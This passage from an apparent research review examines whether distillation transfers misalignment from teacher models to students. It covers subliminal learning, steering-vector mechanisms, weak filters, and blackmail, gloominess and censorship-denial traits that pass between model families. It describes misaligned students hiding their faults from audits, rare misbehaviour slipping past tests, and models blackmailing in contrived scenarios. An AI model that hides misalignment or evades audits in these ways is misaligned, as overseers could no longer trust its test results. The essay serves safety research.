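| Useful abilities and no misalignment | A stronger model it can trust |
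| Misalignment and the skill to hide it | A second dangerous model that passes its tests |
| Little ability and no misalignment | Almost nothing |
| Misalignment that rarely shows | A model that looks safe and occasionally is not |

Prasanna and colleagues recognise that a teacher escapes the bind if the student is both misaligned and able to hide it. They also treat transfer as a matter of degree, and say that neither good outcome is guaranteed. Their argument relies on the assumption that a student below some level of ability cannot fool an audit. But an audit can miss rare misbehaviour even if the student has no skill at hiding it. If a student misbehaves on one task in 10,000, a test of 1,000 tasks has about a 10 percent chance of catching it, while a million tasks in real use would produce about a hundred incidents.

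Partial transfer may well be common. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent and Subliminal Misalignment Through the Lens of Data-Mediated Transfer*, argue that harmful training examples spread misbehaviour unevenly, depending on the structure of the data and the difficulty of the tasks. A developer might use this to steer a student towards one of the good outcomes. It also means that a student can fall between "misaligned" and "benign".

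A clean test result is therefore hard to interpret. The student may be benign, it may be hiding its misalignment, its misbehaviour may be too rare to have appeared, or the teacher may have been aligned from the start. Prasanna and colleagues warn that a student that has inherited misalignment without showing it is particularly dangerous as a monitor.

The bind also complicates Greenblatt's plan. He wants a student about as capable as the teacher, but the more ability the student recovers, the less a developer can assume that it would fail to hide its faults. The choice of student raises another difficulty. Prasanna and colleagues recommended exposing a suspect model by distilling it into its own earlier version from before reinforcement learning, because they found that hidden traits passed on much better between models with a shared base. Greenblatt's cheap case uses a similar student. The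 student that is cheapest to train may therefore also be one of the most likely to inherit the misalignment, and in a frontier model, the earlier version may already have some of the skills needed to fool an audit.

A misaligned student does not prove that its teacher was misaligned, either, because distillation itself might cause strange behaviour. Prasanna, who comments on LessWrong as SebastianP, proposes training another student on data from a trusted model and checking that it stays benign. Roger has expressed a related doubt, though not about distillation. A Claude model will sometimes admit to secretly maximising engagement when testers write the opening words of its answer, and he doesn't think this reveals much about how the model really thinks. A student's confession deserves similar caution unless tests show that students of trusted teachers don't confess to the same thing.

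Prasanna and colleagues tested the two halves of the argument separately. They supported the bind only with a conceptual argument, because no existing test model evades audits in the way the bind requires. In his comments, Prasanna doubted that such evidence would easily persuade a company's leaders. He expected it to have more effect on safety researchers, who might stop trusting the suspect model's safety research and look harder for direct evidence against the model.

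## Whether unwanted traits pass from teacher to student

Greenblatt and Lee both hope that developers can control what a student becomes by controlling the teacher outputs it trains on. To keep out a bad disposition, the obvious method is to filter out every output that shows it. Experiments since July 2025 have found two ways that traits can pass to the student despite such a filter. First, a student can pick up a trait from data with no visible connection to that trait, mostly when the student started from the same weights as its teacher. Second, students from other model families can also pick up a trait from ordinary answers, even after a filter has removed the answers that display it.

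### Subliminal learning

In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) gave a language model (the teacher) a trait, for example by instructing it to love owls, and had it continue lists of numbers. They kept only answers that consisted of numbers in a strict format. Then they trained a fresh copy of the original model (the student) on those lists and asked it about its favourite animal. According to Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026), students of GPT-4.1 teachers named the teacher's favourite animal or tree more than 60 percent of the time, compared with 12 percent for students whose teacher had no favourite.

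A misaligned teacher also produced misaligned students through number lists, even after the team removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. The same happened with step-by-step reasoning, even after the team deleted wrong answers and anything that looked misaligned. Language models could not reliably detect the traits in the data, and the researchers found no sign of the traits when they read through many examples.

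In the discussion on LessWrong, Cloud and colleagues said they had failed to pass on wealth-seeking, and that a student of an owl-loving teacher might start to favour other birds as well. One reader repeated the experiment with GPT-4.1 nano and found that the student also named the owl as its *least* favourite animal about 1 percent of the time, which the original model practically never did. Part of the effect may therefore be a greater tendency to say "owl" rather than a preference for owls. That would not explain the misaligned students, which gave harmful answers to open-ended questions.

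### Why the starting weights matter

Traits mostly did not pass between different models. Numbers from a GPT-4.1 nano teacher affected a student built on GPT-4.1 nano but not one built on Qwen2.5, an open model from Alibaba. Traits did pass in both directions between GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, probably because OpenAI trained both from the same checkpoint.

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem that helps explain this. Suppose one small training step gives a model a trait, shifting its weights by $\Delta_T$, and so makes it the teacher. A copy of the original model then takes one small step towards the teacher's outputs on some unrelated input. If squared error measures the distance between their outputs, the student's own shift $\Delta_S$ satisfies

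$$\Delta_S \approx \eta\,J^{\top}J\,\Delta_T \quad\Rightarrow\quad \Delta_S\cdot\Delta_T \approx \eta\,\lVert J\Delta_T\rVert^2 \ge 0$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size, and $J$ is the matrix of how much each output on that input changes with each weight. A square cannot be negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher, whatever the input. If the student starts from different weights, its own matrix replaces one of the two copies of $J$, so the expression is no longer a square and the student may move toward or away from the teacher.

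The theorem applies only when teacher and student each take a single step, the student learns from logits rather than sampled text, and nobody filters the outputs. Even then, the theorem guarantees only that transfer is not negative, which one reader thought too weak to explain much. One of the researchers defended the theorem but agreed that it alone would not have led them to predict their results.

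The student that needs the least compute in Greenblatt's proposal, the teacher's own base model, is exposed to this kind of transfer because it shares the teacher's starting weights, which a randomly initialized student does not. In *Bitter Lessons from Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee took this as a reason to hope that distillation could turn a deceptive model into an honest one. He argued that a randomly initialized student learns everything from the teacher's outputs, so if those outputs are all safe, the student may not learn whatever the teacher hides. It would learn "what the teacher is pretending to be, not what it actually is". Lee called this explanation speculative.

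Shared weights turn out to help a great deal without being strictly necessary. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, ran the number experiment on versions of Pythia, an open model with 160 million parameters, that differ in their starting weights, in the order of their training data, or in both. They counted the students that gave the teacher's animal a higher probability than any student in a control group did:

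| What teacher and student share | Students that beat every control | Median rise among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Everything (same model) | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Starting weights only | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Data order only | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 points |

One student gained 61 points even though it shared neither starting weights nor training text with its teacher. The gap was narrower in OLMo, another open family, where the median was 9.6 points when teacher and student were the same model and 2.5 when they had different starting weights and different training text. These results don't rule out what Lee hoped, but he has less support for it than he had in 2025. The students had already been pretrained, so the results don't directly test a network that learns everything from its teacher.

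### How the signal travels and how much arrives

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, traced the effect to a steering vector, a fixed set of values that pushes a model's behaviour in one direction when added to its internal activity. They found the vector by comparing the teacher's activity with and without the instruction to love an animal. When they removed it while the teacher wrote its numbers, almost nothing of the preference passed to the students. Students trained on ordinary teacher data developed a closely aligned vector of their own, and cancelling that vector removed more than half of the acquired preference.

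On this account, the vector makes the model favour owls and also slightly disturbs its choice of numbers in a way peculiar to that model. A student built from the same model learns the vector because it helps predict the disturbed numbers, and so comes to favour owls too. Another model represents owls differently, so training on the same numbers does not give it the preference. The account also predicts which traits will transfer. In Qwen2.5, the vectors for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs could not change the model's stated preference, and students did not learn those preferences. These experiments do not test whether a model represents scheming as a single direction of this kind.

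Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, agree that the numbers carry model-specific noise rather than meaning. Adding the same random noise to the weights of teacher and student made transfer 1.9 times stronger in a Gemma model and 1.3 times stronger in a Llama model. If the signal depended on learned associations, such as one between cats and the number nine, the noise should have weakened it. But they found steering vectors in students of steered teachers and not in students of teachers that had been given an instruction. That contradicts Blank and colleagues on the most common version of the experiment, and the mechanism is still unsettled.

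To measure how much gets through, Konig, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, weakened two teachers' tendency to refuse harmful requests. They had the teachers answer up to 1,000 harmless prompts, trained students of the same model on the answers, and tested everything on 100 harmful requests. Their transfer ratio is

$$\tau=\frac{S_{\text{weakened}}-S_{\text{control}}}{T_{\text{weakened}}-T_{\text{normal}}}$$

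where $S$ and $T$ are the percentages of harmful requests that succeeded with the student and the teacher. At the strongest setting, the Qwen2.5 teacher went from 4 percent to 92, and its student reached 60 percent against 6 for the control, so $\tau = 54/88 = 0.61$. Llama 2 behaved differently. Its student stayed at 5 percent or below while the teacher rose to 45, then jumped to 25 percent once the teacher reached 94. Some of this may not be subliminal at all, because the team discarded only broken or repetitive answers. A weakened teacher might also write harmless answers with fewer warnings, and a student could learn from that in the ordinary way.

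In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) had a student model write its own answers to harmless prompts. They trained it using only the probability that a misaligned teacher, built from the same model, would have given each token. Misalignment still passed to the student, and more strongly than when the student imitated the teacher's text. A content filter would help little here, because the student wrote all the text. The result mildly supports Greenblatt's decision to train only on written trajectories.

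### Filtering ordinary answers

In June 2026, Josh Engels and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind studied a more realistic case than training on lists of random numbers, in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail*. SFT stands for supervised fine-tuning, the stage at which a pretrained model learns to imitate example answers, often ones written by another model. A companion Google DeepMind post, *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties*, had traced most of Gemini's safety-relevant traits to pretraining and SFT together, not to reinforcement learning. It warned against assuming the same of other model families. In Greenblatt's reward-hacking example, reinforcement learning causes the problem and imitation is the remedy, but in Gemini at least, imitation is also one source of unwanted traits.

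Engels and Nanda studied three of Gemini's traits: it expresses distress when a tester keeps telling it that it is wrong, doubts that the year is 2026, and resorts to blackmail in a highly contrived test scenario. They trained Gemini 3 Flash, as it was before fine-tuning, on different teachers' answers to the same 10,000 prompts from Olmo 3's training set. The student doubted the date and resorted to blackmail when trained on Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers, but largely did neither when trained on the answers Olmo had originally learned from. Distress fell with these new prompts regardless of which teacher answered them, so the teacher seems to matter less for that trait.

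They then looked for the answers responsible. For 540 of the 10,000 prompts, at least one of the two answers involved role-play. Using Gemini's answers for those prompts and the Olmo answers for the rest was enough to produce blackmail, and the reverse was enough to remove it. Deleting those prompts, as a filter would, had almost no effect. The 734 prompts involving dates gave the same pattern for date confusion. Engels and Nanda suspect that Gemini blackmails because it is inclined to play roles, and that when the clearest examples are removed, related behaviour in the remaining answers still passes on the trait. They don't know which of those answers are responsible.

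They counted the result as evidence against subliminal learning because Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro started from different weights. Tang and colleagues' later findings weaken that argument slightly. Still, transfer between different models was usually weak in those experiments, so ordinary generalisation from milder examples, or from the overall character of the answers, seems the more likely cause.

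### Conmy's replication

Arthur Conmy, who had worked with Nanda on the steering-vector paper, repeated the study in July 2026 with openly available models. In his post on hereditary traits, the teachers and students came from different model families, which rules out most subliminal learning. Each student trained for one pass over answers to about 20,000 prompts from the same Olmo collection, and the training adjusted only a small set of added weights.

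For negative emotion, the teacher was Gemma 3 27B and the student was the base version of Qwen3.5 9B. Conmy removed every prompt or answer that a judging model scored 1 or more out of 10 for negative emotion. The student still averaged 0.68 when a tester kept telling it that it was wrong, which was higher than the average for a student of a Llama teacher. Combining several passes of the judge removed about twice as many answers but lowered the average only to 0.63. The student was much milder than its teacher, and most of its bad scores were ones and twos. Conmy also tested whether the student had come to believe it was Gemma and was acting the part. When he deleted every answer that mentioned Gemma or Google, the student no longer identified as Gemma but was just as gloomy.

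Blackmail passed to one student but hardly to the other. Gemma 4 31B blackmails in nearly every run of the test, yet the Qwen student trained on its answers did so in at most 1 percent of runs. Training on Gemma's answers raised the rate from about 5 percent to 26 percent in Nemotron 3 Super, a 120-billion-parameter Nvidia model that had already had chat training. Conmy could not explain the difference, since both students engaged with the scenario and both used its tools clumsily. Deleting the 844 prompts related to role-play left Nemotron's rate at 26 percent. Replacing the answers to those prompts with answers from the chat version of Qwen3.5 9B, which rarely blackmails, cut it to 8.7 percent.

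The third trait was denial of facts that the Chinese government censors. The teacher, again the chat version of Qwen3.5 9B, denied about 44 percent of the documented facts in the test. The student, Llama 3.2 3B, denied about 1 percent before training and about 35 percent afterwards, even though a filter had removed the answers it flagged as sensitive about China, which were only 4 in 20,000. Conmy then added 660 prompts about China. The student's denials rose to 48 percent when the teacher answered these prompts and fell to around 5 percent when a more honest model did.

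Developers do better to supply good answers where the trait would show than to delete bad ones, which does little. But they need to know where to look. Role-play was not an obvious source of blackmail, and Conmy thought finding such links might take human judgment that is hard to automate.

None of these traits closely resembles scheming, because testers can elicit them with the right question and the teachers don't try to hide them. Two of Conmy's students were small and the large one was only lightly trained, so transfer might be higher or lower if a company rebuilt a frontier model on millions of trajectories. The censorship result is the closest to scheming. The student learned to deny facts about a subject that hardly appeared in its data, much as a schemer's plans would not appear in the work a developer selects for distillation. A better filter might still have helped, since early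 follow-up work by other researchers suggests that general political content may transmit the trait.

### Aligned teachers and faithful reasoning

If bad traits can pass to a student, good ones might too. A commenter on Lee and colleagues' June 2025 post proposed distilling a small, aligned teacher into a larger student and then using reinforcement learning to raise the student's performance, so that companies would no longer have to build a capable unaligned model first and then align it. One of the paper's authors replied that the results weakly suggested visible good behaviour would transfer, and might even become harder to undo. A pretrained model may contain many personas, some misaligned, and distillation after safety training might pass on mainly the chosen one. The author was much less sure about hidden goals, and worried that misalignment could arise during the later reinforcement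 learning.

The first half of that answer has held up well. Askin and colleagues found that an aligned teacher restored good behaviour in misaligned students, and Conmy's honest answers about China had a similar effect on a single trait. Neither experiment dealt with hidden goals or included the reinforcement learning after distillation that the commenter's plan requires.

Another commenter wanted to use distillation to make a model's written reasoning more faithful, a truer record of how it reaches its answers. A developer would collect the best model's reasoning and discard whatever seemed unfaithful, based on, for example, signs of deception in the model's internal activity. The developer would perhaps also discard any discussion of monitoring, then distil the rest into a new model and test whether that model was harder to train to fool its monitors.

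The paper's team replied that it would probably work better to train the teacher to reason faithfully, or to unlearn unfaithful reasoning, before distilling. They were concerned about the leak through logits that Foote described to Roger. A teacher writing faithful reasoning may still give non-negligible probability to unfaithful reasoning, and a student that matches those probabilities learns both. Training on sampled text would expose the student to less of this. The 2026 experiments still support the team's preference, since changing the teacher's answers worked where deleting them failed, though nobody in those experiments tried this on faithfulness.
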